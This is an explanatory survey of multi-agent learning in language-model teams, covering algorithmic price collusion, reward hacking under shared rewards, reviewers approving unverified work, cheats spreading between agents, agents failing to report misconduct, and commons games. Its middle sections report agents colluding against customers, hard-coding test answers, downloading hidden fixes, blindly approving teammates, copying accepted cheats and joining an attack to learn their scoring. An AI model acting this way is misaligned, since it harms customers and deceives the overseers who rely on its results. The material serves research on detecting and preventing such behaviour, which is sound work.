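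With a third player, even an equilibrium policy may not protect a player from losses. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them 1 point each. If all three choose at random, each averages 0 and none can gain by changing alone. But if two of them always choose 0 while the third keeps choosing at random, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 point per round on average, while each of the others gains half a point.

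### When rivals cooperate against their customers

Competing sellers can form this kind of alliance without an agreement because their game is not zero-sum, and both can gain if customers pay more. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 when both charge a high price and 5 when both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. In a single round, a seller earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does, so competition should keep prices low.

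In a repeated game, each seller can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Suppose both charge the high price, but any price cut leads to two rounds of low prices before both return to the high price. A seller that cuts its price gains 5 immediately and then loses 5 in each of the next two rounds. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, those losses are worth 4.5 and 4.05, or 8.55 in total, which is more than the seller gained from the cut.

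In a 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, with each agent rewarded only for its own profit and no way to send messages. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to high prices.

In 2024, Fish and colleagues extended this work to language models and found that pricing agents based on them also reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, summarise this and related research as showing that language-model agents can collude, or divide a market between them, without being explicitly told to.

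This training succeeds for the sellers, because every agent earns more. The customers are part of the environment and no learning agent acts on their behalf, so a designer can't assume that rivalry between agents will protect people outside the game. However, punishing price cuts is a convention that sellers trained separately may not share.

### Self-play with language models

Self-play is attractive for language models because it supplies endless opponents without requiring people to write problems or grade answers. Zhang's (2026) survey of training methods, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, includes two prominent examples, SPIRAL and MARSHAL.

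SPIRAL, released in 2025, has one model play both sides of simple zero-sum games, such as noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the poker game alone improved its results on mathematics and general reasoning tests by more than 8%. The developers attribute this to habits useful in both the game and the tests, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

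Self-play can also make a model stop reasoning. The two sides of a game often have unequal chances of winning. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average score is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. A shared baseline of 0 doesn't account for this difference, which adds noise to the updates. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline for each role in each game. Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning before its moves, and its performance in mathematics fell sharply.

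MARSHAL, also from 2025, trains a model by self-play on both competitive and cooperative games. It estimates an advantage for each turn and normalises the advantages separately for each role, much as *Dr. MAS* does for teams. The model's scores rose by up to 28.7% on games it had not trained on. Using the trained model in existing multi-agent systems improved their results on reasoning tests by 3.5% on average. That average is a better guide to what the method adds than the largest gain, which was 10% on one set of competition mathematics problems.

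Zhang classifies both methods as direct studies of reward and credit, but only indirect evidence on evaluation and safety. Better mathematics scores show that self-play can teach something useful outside a game, but they don't measure how easily an opponent could exploit the model within one. Measuring that would require freezing the model and training a new opponent to beat it, as researchers did with KataGo.

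## How teams game the reward they share

The hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes were exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Agents can also exploit a flaw in the reward, by raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. This is called reward hacking. Sharing the reward does not prevent it, because every agent gains when a teammate finds a way to raise the score without doing the task.

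### How a bonus pays for useless helpers

Suppose a language model called the orchestrator answers research questions and can start other agents to help. It earns 1 point for a correct answer. To teach it to divide the work, the designer adds 0.05 points for each helper it starts. The orchestrator is right 80% of the time when it works alone. Its first attempts to use three helpers lower this to 70%, but with practice it would reach 90%. It can also do all the work itself and start ten helpers that do nothing.

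| Plan | Correct answers | Average reward without bonus | Average reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three helpers, clumsy | 70% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Three helpers, skilled | 90% | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Ten idle helpers | 80% | 0.80 | 1.30 |

The bonus makes clumsy delegation earn more than working alone, as the designer intended, but having ten idle helpers earns the most. Even if the helpers got in the way and reduced accuracy to 60%, the reward would be 1.10, which is more than skilled delegation earns.

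No fixed bonus per helper solves this, because the bonus must be above 0.033 for clumsy delegation to beat working alone and below 0.014 for skilled delegation to beat ten idle helpers.

Better credit assignment doesn't help either. An idle helper's difference reward is 0.05, which is what it contributes to the score. With a less noisy learning signal, the team would only settle on the ten idle helpers sooner.

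### What a team adds to the problem

A single agent can also exploit a bad reward, but David Manheim argued early on that having several agents makes such problems worse. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) classifies failures that involve several learning systems, and describes them as more complex than single-agent failures and potentially harder to prevent. They can occur even when nobody intends to build conflicting systems. Manheim argued that multi-agent failures already mattered because machine learning was in wide use, in reply to some sceptics who thought it was too early to worry about AI safety.

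Agents that share a reward don't conflict with one another, but this creates other problems. One is that a team searches more widely for exploitable flaws than a single agent would. If each of nine agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw during an attempt, at least one of them finds it in 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%, of attempts. One discovery raises everyone's reward. A team-level advantage then reinforces everything the agents did in that attempt, and if they share weights, they all learn from it. A teammate that exposed the trick would lower its own reward, whereas a competitor might gain by exposing it.

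A team can also split an exploit among its members. One agent might find the expected answers in a folder and post them as notes. A second could write a program that reproduces them, and a third could report that the program passes every test. The second and third agents may not know they are part of an exploit. No agent's work contains the whole exploit, so a designer who checks the agents one at a time could easily miss it.

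### Kimi K2.5's temporary bonuses

The Chinese company Moonshot had to deal with both too little delegation and too much when it trained Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. In its announcement of the model, Kimi gives the orchestrator's reward as

$$R=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term is a bonus for starting sub-agents, the second is a bonus for the rate at which they finish their subtasks, and the last scores the result of the task.

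The bonus for starting sub-agents is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. In the example, an orchestrator rewarded only for correct answers would lose 0.10 by delegating badly, so training would discourage delegation before the orchestrator had practised enough to gain 0.10 from it. Serial collapse is a local optimum, like the one in which the weaker footballer stops shooting.

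The finishing bonus is meant to prevent the opposite failure, "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. The bonus makes unfinished subtasks less rewarding, but a sub-agent told only to reply "done" also finishes. If the example included a finishing bonus of up to 0.20, ten such sub-agents would bring the reward to 1.50, while three skilled ones would bring it to 1.25 at most.

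Moonshot's stronger safeguard is to reduce both bonuses to zero during training. By the end, the reward depends only on the result, so skilled delegation earns 0.90 in the example and ten idle helpers earn 0.80. But the safeguard works only if the orchestrator practises real delegation while the bonuses last. If it spends that time starting idle helpers, it will be no better at dividing work once the bonuses are gone.

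Moonshot also measured the length of an attempt in a way that favours useful parallel work:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

Here S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i is the number that sub-agent i takes. Among the sub-agents in each stage, only the slowest counts towards the total. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to hand out 30 steps of work. The total is 31 if one sub-agent does all of it and 11 if three share it equally. Adding ten helpers that stop after one step leaves the total at 11, so this measure neither rewards nor penalises useless helpers.

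Moonshot froze the sub-agents, which were copies of the model from earlier in training, because the shared result would have been an unreliable training signal for them. Freezing them also limits reward hacking, because they can't learn to make trivial work look finished, but it stops them from learning to work together better.

During training, the reward and the amount of parallel work both rose. In broad searches, the trained swarm matched a single agent's performance with at most a third of the critical steps, and in some cases less than a quarter. Some of the delegation was therefore useful, but we can't tell from this which part of the reward was responsible. Zhang notes that the public material lacks the detail needed to reproduce the training, including how quickly the bonuses fell. Moonshot also gives no figure for how often spurious parallelism occurred.

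Zhang describes the parallel bonus as a reward for real speed-up, but Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for starting sub-agents. Starting idle sub-agents would earn nothing under Zhang's description but could earn the bonus under Moonshot's.

Running more agents doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured the average number of sub-agents working at once, and how much faster the work went than it would have in sequence. Kimi K2.5 had the highest average, but it sped up the work no more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents. Waiting and repeated work could explain this, so it isn't evidence that K2.5 was still optimising for the old bonus. Moonshot used the same training method for K2.6, which can direct up to 300 sub-agents, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

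### A penalty for hiring too few agents

Avalon-M1's penalty for not using the full hiring budget creates a similar incentive. Zarov and colleagues deducted points for each unused place to force the model to learn to work in an organisation.

If each unused place costs w points, hiring another specialist pays whenever

$$\Delta R_{\text{task}}>-w$$

where ΔR_task is the change in the reward from the task itself. An organisation therefore gains by hiring a specialist that does nothing, and even one that does harm, as long as the harm is smaller than w. Zarov and colleagues set w separately for each environment to suit its scale of rewards. Unlike Moonshot, they don't describe reducing the incentive during training.

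In long training tasks, coordination took 12% of an organisation's working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Whether the extra specialists are worth that time depends on the task, as these results from the trained model show.

| Benchmark | No specialists | Up to two | Up to four | Up to eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench), score | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
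| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard), score | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Betting (KellyBench), return | −4.4% | −11.5% | −13.6% | −22.8% |

An incentive to fill all eight places suits the professional work but not the other two benchmarks. The penalty may not have caused these losses, since some tasks are hard to divide. Zarov and colleagues also varied the budget and trained on some attempts with no specialists, so not all of the training used large teams.

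### The flaws in Avalon-M1's training tasks

The training tasks contained many more opportunities for reward hacking. Zarov and colleagues checked the 147 environments before and during training and made 305 fixes across 114 of the underlying code repositories.

Every one to three days, they examined 10,000 to 100,000 working sessions. They searched for suspicious actions, such as reading files used for grading, and for large clusters of sessions with identical scores, which usually meant a constant answer earned that score. They also reconstructed the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment to see what it really did. They confirmed each finding in the original logs before acting on it.

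| Flaw | Environments affected | Typical fix |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal answers or hidden tests | 60 | Report only correctness, scores and counts |
| Agents can find the solution in files, old versions of the code or online | 14 | Remove the solution, add tests only at grading and restrict internet access |
| Work that should be original relies on an existing program | 15 | Check the source code and how the program is built |
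| A stored list of answers replaces a working program | 2 | Generate new test cases for each submission |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Give no credit for what a constant answer or guessing would earn |
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 | Reward only the final result and compare it with doing nothing |

These are counts of flawed environments. Agents didn't necessarily exploit every flaw, but exploiting one could bring large gains. In one environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent instead used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the public test programs, and stored them in a list. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. The environment already altered the test programs to catch this trick, but it changed only names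 and spacing, and the agent's list still worked despite those changes.

In another environment, the task was to produce a graphics driver. Rejecting the input was the correct response in 93% of one group of visible tests. The three best scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of each came from always rejecting the input. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

For tasks where a program must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, one of the fixes was a measure called Youden's J:

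$$J=\text{share of valid inputs accepted}+\text{share of invalid inputs rejected}-1$$

Always rejecting scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and guessing at random scores ½ + ½ − 1 = 0 on average. A perfect program scores 1. On simple accuracy, always rejecting would score 93% if 93% of the inputs were invalid.

When one way of getting a solution was blocked, agents often found another. In one set of programming tasks, agents could find the correct fix in the code's history. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project's code or the fix from the internet. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

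Many types of flaw were first noticed in the agents' work rather than in reviews of the environments' code. The audit counted flaws by environment, not by team size, so we can't tell whether organisations of agents found more flaws than a lone agent would have.

Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves in other situations. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks became more likely to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

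### Padded messages, needless tool calls and unreliable judges

Designers of language-model teams can reward messages and tool calls as well as results. Zhang's survey describes ways of gaming each of these rewards, but some of these ways have more evidence than others.

When a judge scores agents' messages, the agents may learn to write longer ones to collect more credit. Zhang reports that this has happened in debate systems, but gives no figure for how often. One method in the survey, Debate-as-Reward, bases its reward on how the debate is resolved instead of on length.

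Rewarding successful tool calls can lead agents to make calls they don't need. Avalon-M1's audit found rewards that rose with the number of calls, so designers do make this mistake, but Zarov and colleagues don't report how much the agents gained from it. Two other systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, make the reward for tool calls depend on the result of the task. This removes the incentive to make extra calls in a failed attempt, but agents can still add unnecessary calls to a successful one. If the bonus for helpers in the earlier example applied only to correct answers, a team with ten idle helpers would still average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20, compared with 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.04 for a team with three skilled ones.

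Judges can become unreliable too. Zhang warns that when a judge comes from the same family of models as the agents, the two can drift together until the judge's scores no longer separate good work from bad. The evidence for this is weaker. Even when ReMA's training collapsed under a second model's scoring, exploitation of the judge was only a suspected cause. Special benchmarks can detect this drift but don't prevent it. CriticLean trains its judge against Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so the standard doesn't depend on another model's scores. This works only for tasks that a formal program can check.

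### Stronger signals and more targets

Rewarding intermediate steps can help distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones when every attempt at a task fails. But it also gives agents another number to raise, often one less closely tied to the task than the final result is.

Let S be the score for the result, and let each intermediate reward rₖ have a weight λₖ:

$$R=S+\sum_k\lambda_k r_k$$

Gaming one of these rewards raises the team's total reward whenever λₖrₖ rises by more than S falls. Capping the bonuses therefore limits the damage. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the bonuses can add at most 0.05 in total, agents never gain by giving up more than five percentage points of success. A bonus for every helper or message has no such limit.

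Even a tiny bonus can have a large effect when training compares attempts in groups. On an easy task, every attempt may succeed, so their rewards differ only by the bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.001 per helper, and four successful attempts use 0, 0, 10 and 10 helpers. The rewards are 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01, and the advantages are −0.005, −0.005, 0.005 and 0.005. Many methods then divide by the standard deviation, here 0.005, so the advantages become −1, −1, 1 and 1. They would be the same if the first two attempts had failed. This is a good reason to remove a temporary bonus completely instead of leaving a small one.

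A designer can sometimes avoid a separate bonus by changing how the task measures progress. Many of Avalon-M1's environments give credit for partial progress, such as the share of tests a program passes before the deadline. Parallel work then earns more only if it produces more, so an idle specialist adds nothing to the reward. The tests can still contain flaws, and in Avalon-M1 the hiring penalty restores some of the incentive to add idle specialists.

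Zhang suggests that adding more intermediate rewards may create more opportunities for gaming. In the survey, methods with many such rewards typically report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. These methods can't be compared directly, so Zhang presents the link to gaming as a hypothesis. Designers also have little guidance on how much weight to give each reward. All the methods Zhang reviewed that combine several rewards used weights set by hand, and none adjusted them automatically based on measurements taken during training.

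## When teammates approve, copy or keep quiet about bad work

A designer who can't check everything a team produces may want the agents to check each other. Zarov and colleagues found that the share of Avalon-M1's organisations with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67% during training. But reviewers are also trying to increase their own reward, and approving work without reading it can be an easy way to do that. Agents can also copy a teammate's cheat, or refuse to take part in misconduct but not report it to anyone outside the team.

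### Why two reviewers stop checking

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game that Shi and colleagues had designed earlier that year. Two language-model agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, they solve separate tasks, such as analysing code, and then approve or reject each other's answers. An agent may approve only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. The logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule always requires them to reject.

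Both agents receive the same score, which depends on how many of the two verdicts were correct:

$$R = 10\,\big(\mathbf 1[v_A=y_B]+\mathbf 1[v_B=y_A]\big)$$

Here v_A is 1 if agent A approves B's work and 0 if it rejects it, and y_B is 1 if that work is correct and 0 if it isn't. v_B and y_A are defined the same way with the agents swapped.

If B's work is correct with probability p, approving it earns an average of 10p points and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so approving without evidence earns more whenever p is above ½. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues trained, solves about 87% of its tasks, so approving without evidence earns about 8.7 points on average and following the rule earns about 1.3.

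A gains from blind approval because the score depends on whether the work was correct, not on whether the reviewer had the evidence the rule requires. Sharing the score does not create this incentive. B's verdict adds the same amount whatever A decides, so A would gain just as much if the score covered only A's own verdict.

Agents respond to the incentive even without training. After each episode, they learn whether their verdicts were right and write a private note for later episodes. An agent that follows the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong. In the records Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first approved work without the log, although their instructions told them to maximise their score while complying with the rule.

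Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents approve without the log, even if they have made no secret agreement. Collusion occurred in 93.6% of runs across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested. More capable models were not reliably more careful. On Luo and colleagues' ten test task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) but colluded in 82% of episodes.

A designer might try to fix this by penalising the approval of bad work. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, and deduct a further λ for approving work that is wrong. The average rewards without evidence are then

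$$\text{approve: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda) \qquad\quad \text{reject: } (1-p)-p$$

and approving pays more as long as

$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.87 the right-hand side is 11.4, so rejecting becomes the better choice only when the extra penalty exceeds 11.4. That threshold rises to 36 if agents are right 95% of the time, and to 196 at 99%. Blind approval therefore gets harder to deter as agents get better at their tasks. A very large penalty that rarely applies also makes the training signal noisier.

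Removing the incentive later may not stop the collusion either. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cahyono in which agents that had begun to collude kept approving unverified work after the incentive was gone and they had a new partner.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

PROVE, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, trains agents on a different reward, which depends on whether the log arrived:

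| What the reviewer has | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, and the work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting the work is better whatever the value of p. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting unseen work, so agents have a reason to send and read logs when they can. During the game, agents still see the original score and the same discouraging feedback.

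The method also rewards each step separately. A verdict earns the reward in the table, and a message earns the average reward for the two verdicts. An agent's private note earns the reward for that agent's next verdict. Work on the task itself earns +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. Training then compares each step with the same step in other attempts at the same tasks.

Assigning a single advantage value to a whole attempt would be less precise. Suppose three attempts each contain one improper approval and a fourth contains two. Their totals are −1, −1, −1 and −2, for an average of −1.25. The first three are above average, so training would reinforce everything in them, including the improper approvals.

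Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. Collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, and individual approvals without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5% of verdicts.

Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.2 to +4.0 points, so a modest loss is still possible. Crediting agents for their own tasks seemed to protect their accuracy. After four rounds of training, a version without that credit solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method and 85.8% for the untrained model.

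A model that rejected everything would also have a collusion rate of zero. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a version of the game in which agents could send the whole log. When the whole log arrived, the trained model approved the work 92.3% of the time and the untrained model 92.0%. However, the trained agents still approved without a complete log in 33.0% of their verdicts, down from 47.5%. In nearly two thirds of these cases, the reviewer had received at least 90% of the log, or all of it in a slightly different format that the automatic check missed.

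The trained agents still rarely approved work without the log when paired with an untrained partner. They did so in 8.5% of their verdicts, compared with 69.0% for their partners. Collusion requires both agents, so training just one reduced it to 8.5% of episodes. But working with a trained agent did not make the untrained one a better reviewer.

The results held when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit, but all the experiments used the same game. The method also needs evidence that a program can check without relying on the agents. A rule such as "approve the code only after the tests pass" would meet this requirement, but there is no comparable log when a reviewer is asked whether an argument is convincing.

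### How an accepted cheat spreads

Passing a test is good evidence that code is correct only if the test itself is correct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

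The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents all had fixed weights. They were imitating text they had just read, which is called in-context learning, rather than learning from a shared reward.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. Each entry had a label, "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

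A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

Vaid also tested several ways to stop the spread. The rows below come from separate experiments, so the starting rates differ.

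| What Vaid added | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record, with the cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |
| One warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 2.5% |

Warnings worked much better when the cheat was not already labelled "accepted" in the record. After the same chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labelled "accepted".

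Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, possibly because they could still learn from the record how to pass a test that every honest program failed. Vaid suggests withholding the "accepted" label until the code passes hidden tests, and testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

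Cheating also spread when submissions were unlabelled. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

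How long the effect lasted seems to depend on what stayed in the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. We would expect this pattern if the agents were imitating what was in their context, since their weights had not changed.

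All five OpenAI models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

### When training produces the first cheat

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instead began with agents that had learned to cheat in training. The agents first learned from synthetic documents about the software that runs the tests, then practised programming problems with a reward for passing those tests. The agents found ways to make the software report a pass for programs that did not work. Each agent was trained on its own results, so they did not share a reward either.

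Hu and colleagues then showed code from two of these agents to 14 other models with fixed weights. The examples came from different tasks and had all passed the tests. With ten examples from an agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was the most resistant of these four, whereas the resistant model in Vaid's experiments came from Anthropic. The two studies used different models and cheats, so neither shows that one company's models are generally safer.

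A low cheating rate on the first attempt can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of the cases where it failed and could revise its program. Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied cheats from this source's code, even when it could revise a failed program, but it did follow the source's cheating plans. Llama cheated on 40.9% of problems when the source planned the work and could revise the plan after a failure, and on none with an ordinary planner.

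Source agents that had only learned from the documents, or had only practised with the reward, passed on almost no cheats through their code.

Can a cheat survive after the agent that introduced it has left? Suppose each new agent sees k passing programs from the agent before it. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that it passes when none of them is. If a small share x of the programs are cheats, the agent sees one with a probability of about kx. Cheats then make up about kxθ/u of the programs it passes on, so at each step their share is multiplied by

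$$\mathcal R=\frac{k\theta}{u}$$

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.625 if agents pass 80% of the time without cheating, and the cheat dies out because honest programs outnumber it. If they pass only 25% of the time, R is 2 and the cheat spreads. The experiments followed this pattern. On the full set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, which an ordinary agent solved at most half the time, one type of cheat became more common along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the source had left. Code comments justifying it also became more frequent and persuasive.

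Separate reviewers blocked most of the cheats that came from the source's plans. But most reviewers approved more cheats when they could see that a program had passed the tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

Training a team on a shared reward would reinforce cheats that teammates accept, so agents could keep copying them in later conversations. Neither study tested this.

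### Refusing to take part without telling anyone

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated. According to the report, about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. None of the agents alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR did not investigate how training had led to the behaviour.

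Zarov and colleagues tested whether agents trained on a shared reward would tell people about misconduct. They took ten versions of Avalon-M1-Mini, saved between steps 50 and 200 of its training, and ran each one 30 times in three simulated scenarios:

- **Taking control.** Eight agents can override a human committee or raise concerns with an independent inspector.
- **A doctored safety report.** Engineers can sign a false report about a dangerous product or inform the regulator.
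- **A cyberattack.** Other agents press the team to join an attack that would earn credit for an unsolvable task. The team can alert the people running the evaluation.

The agents kept refusing to do harm. None took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage of training. Reporting rates changed much more. The table shows the share of runs with a report to humans, except in the second row, which shows the share of engineers who informed the regulator.

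| Scenario | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | 100% | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Doctored safety report | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | 77% | 0–3% | 0% |

Reporting fell and stayed low in two of the three scenarios. In the safety-report scenario, it returned to 68% at step 190 before falling again, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 is not statistically significant. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents that applied pressure used a different version of the model from step 186 onwards, but reporting had already almost disappeared by step 150.

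In most runs, at least one agent still knew that it could report the attack. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of runs. By step 200, this had fallen to 70%.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting outsiders, but their experiments did not isolate the cause. The missing reward may not fully explain the decline, because when an action doesn't affect the score, the updates that make it more or less likely cancel out on average. If reporting lowered the score, for example by using up time before the deadline, training would discourage it.

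The shared reward may not be the cause, since there was no single-agent control. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues in which language models working alone also reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or offered alternatives to reporting.

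## Tests in games about shared resources

Agents that have learned to work together on tasks may still overuse a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, and destroy it. In a fishery, each agent usually keeps its own catch, which makes the game mixed-motive. An agent can cooperate well in the tasks it trained on but badly in a new game. It can also keep to a safe limit it is given but be unable to find that limit for itself. Most tests measure only one of these abilities.

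### The GovSim fishery

Many recent tests build on GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches, and the fish they leave then double, up to the maximum of 100. With a stock of S and a total catch of H, the next month's stock is

$$S' = \min\big(100,\ 2(S-H)\big)$$

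If fewer than 5 tons remain after the harvest, the lake collapses and nobody catches anything again.

A full lake returns to 100 tons only if the five agents leave at least 50. They can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, which gives every agent 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and get nothing more.

Overfishing still benefits the agent that does it. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80. To refill the lake, the group must again leave 50, so it can take only 30 the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the overfisher gets 26 tons instead of 20, the others get 16 each, and the group catches 10 tons less in total.

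### From apples to language models

Researchers studied this problem in trained agents well before language models could play these games. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) used a game now called commons harvest, in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return once a patch is picked bare. All the agents have to hold back to preserve the apples, whereas in Cleanup, the river game, some agents have to do extra work. Each agent learned separately and was rewarded for the apples it collected. As the agents got better at collecting, they stripped the patches, and everyone's harvest fell.

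Agents that show restraint with familiar partners may also stop doing so with unfamiliar ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced more than 80 test scenarios that place trained agents with unfamiliar partners. The designers could create new scenarios by training new partners instead of writing each scenario by hand. The scenarios cover social dilemmas, reciprocity, resource sharing and the division of tasks. They exposed weaknesses in standard training methods that the training scores had not revealed.

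*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which tests whether language models can sustain a shared resource in a fishery and two similar dilemmas. All but the most powerful models failed, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to the successes.

### How newer models do

Some models now sustain a shared resource in every run, but the result depends heavily on the rules. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120. The money left after each round doubles, up to a maximum of $120. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs. The reasoning model o4-mini did so in only two.

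GPT-4o-mini did surprisingly well for a small and fairly old model, perhaps because of the payoffs. Agents in GovSim earn nothing that month from fish they leave in the lake, but Borah's agents also split the value of whatever they leave in the pool. Taking another $3 raises an agent's payoff by 1 and reduces its share of the remainder by 0.75, so leaving that $3 in the pool lowers its total payoff by only 0.25.

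The balance of power between agents also affected whether they sustained the pool. When one agent could move last and take everything that remained, GPT-4o still sustained the pool in every run, o3 did so in 40% of runs, and the other four models, including GPT-5, never did.

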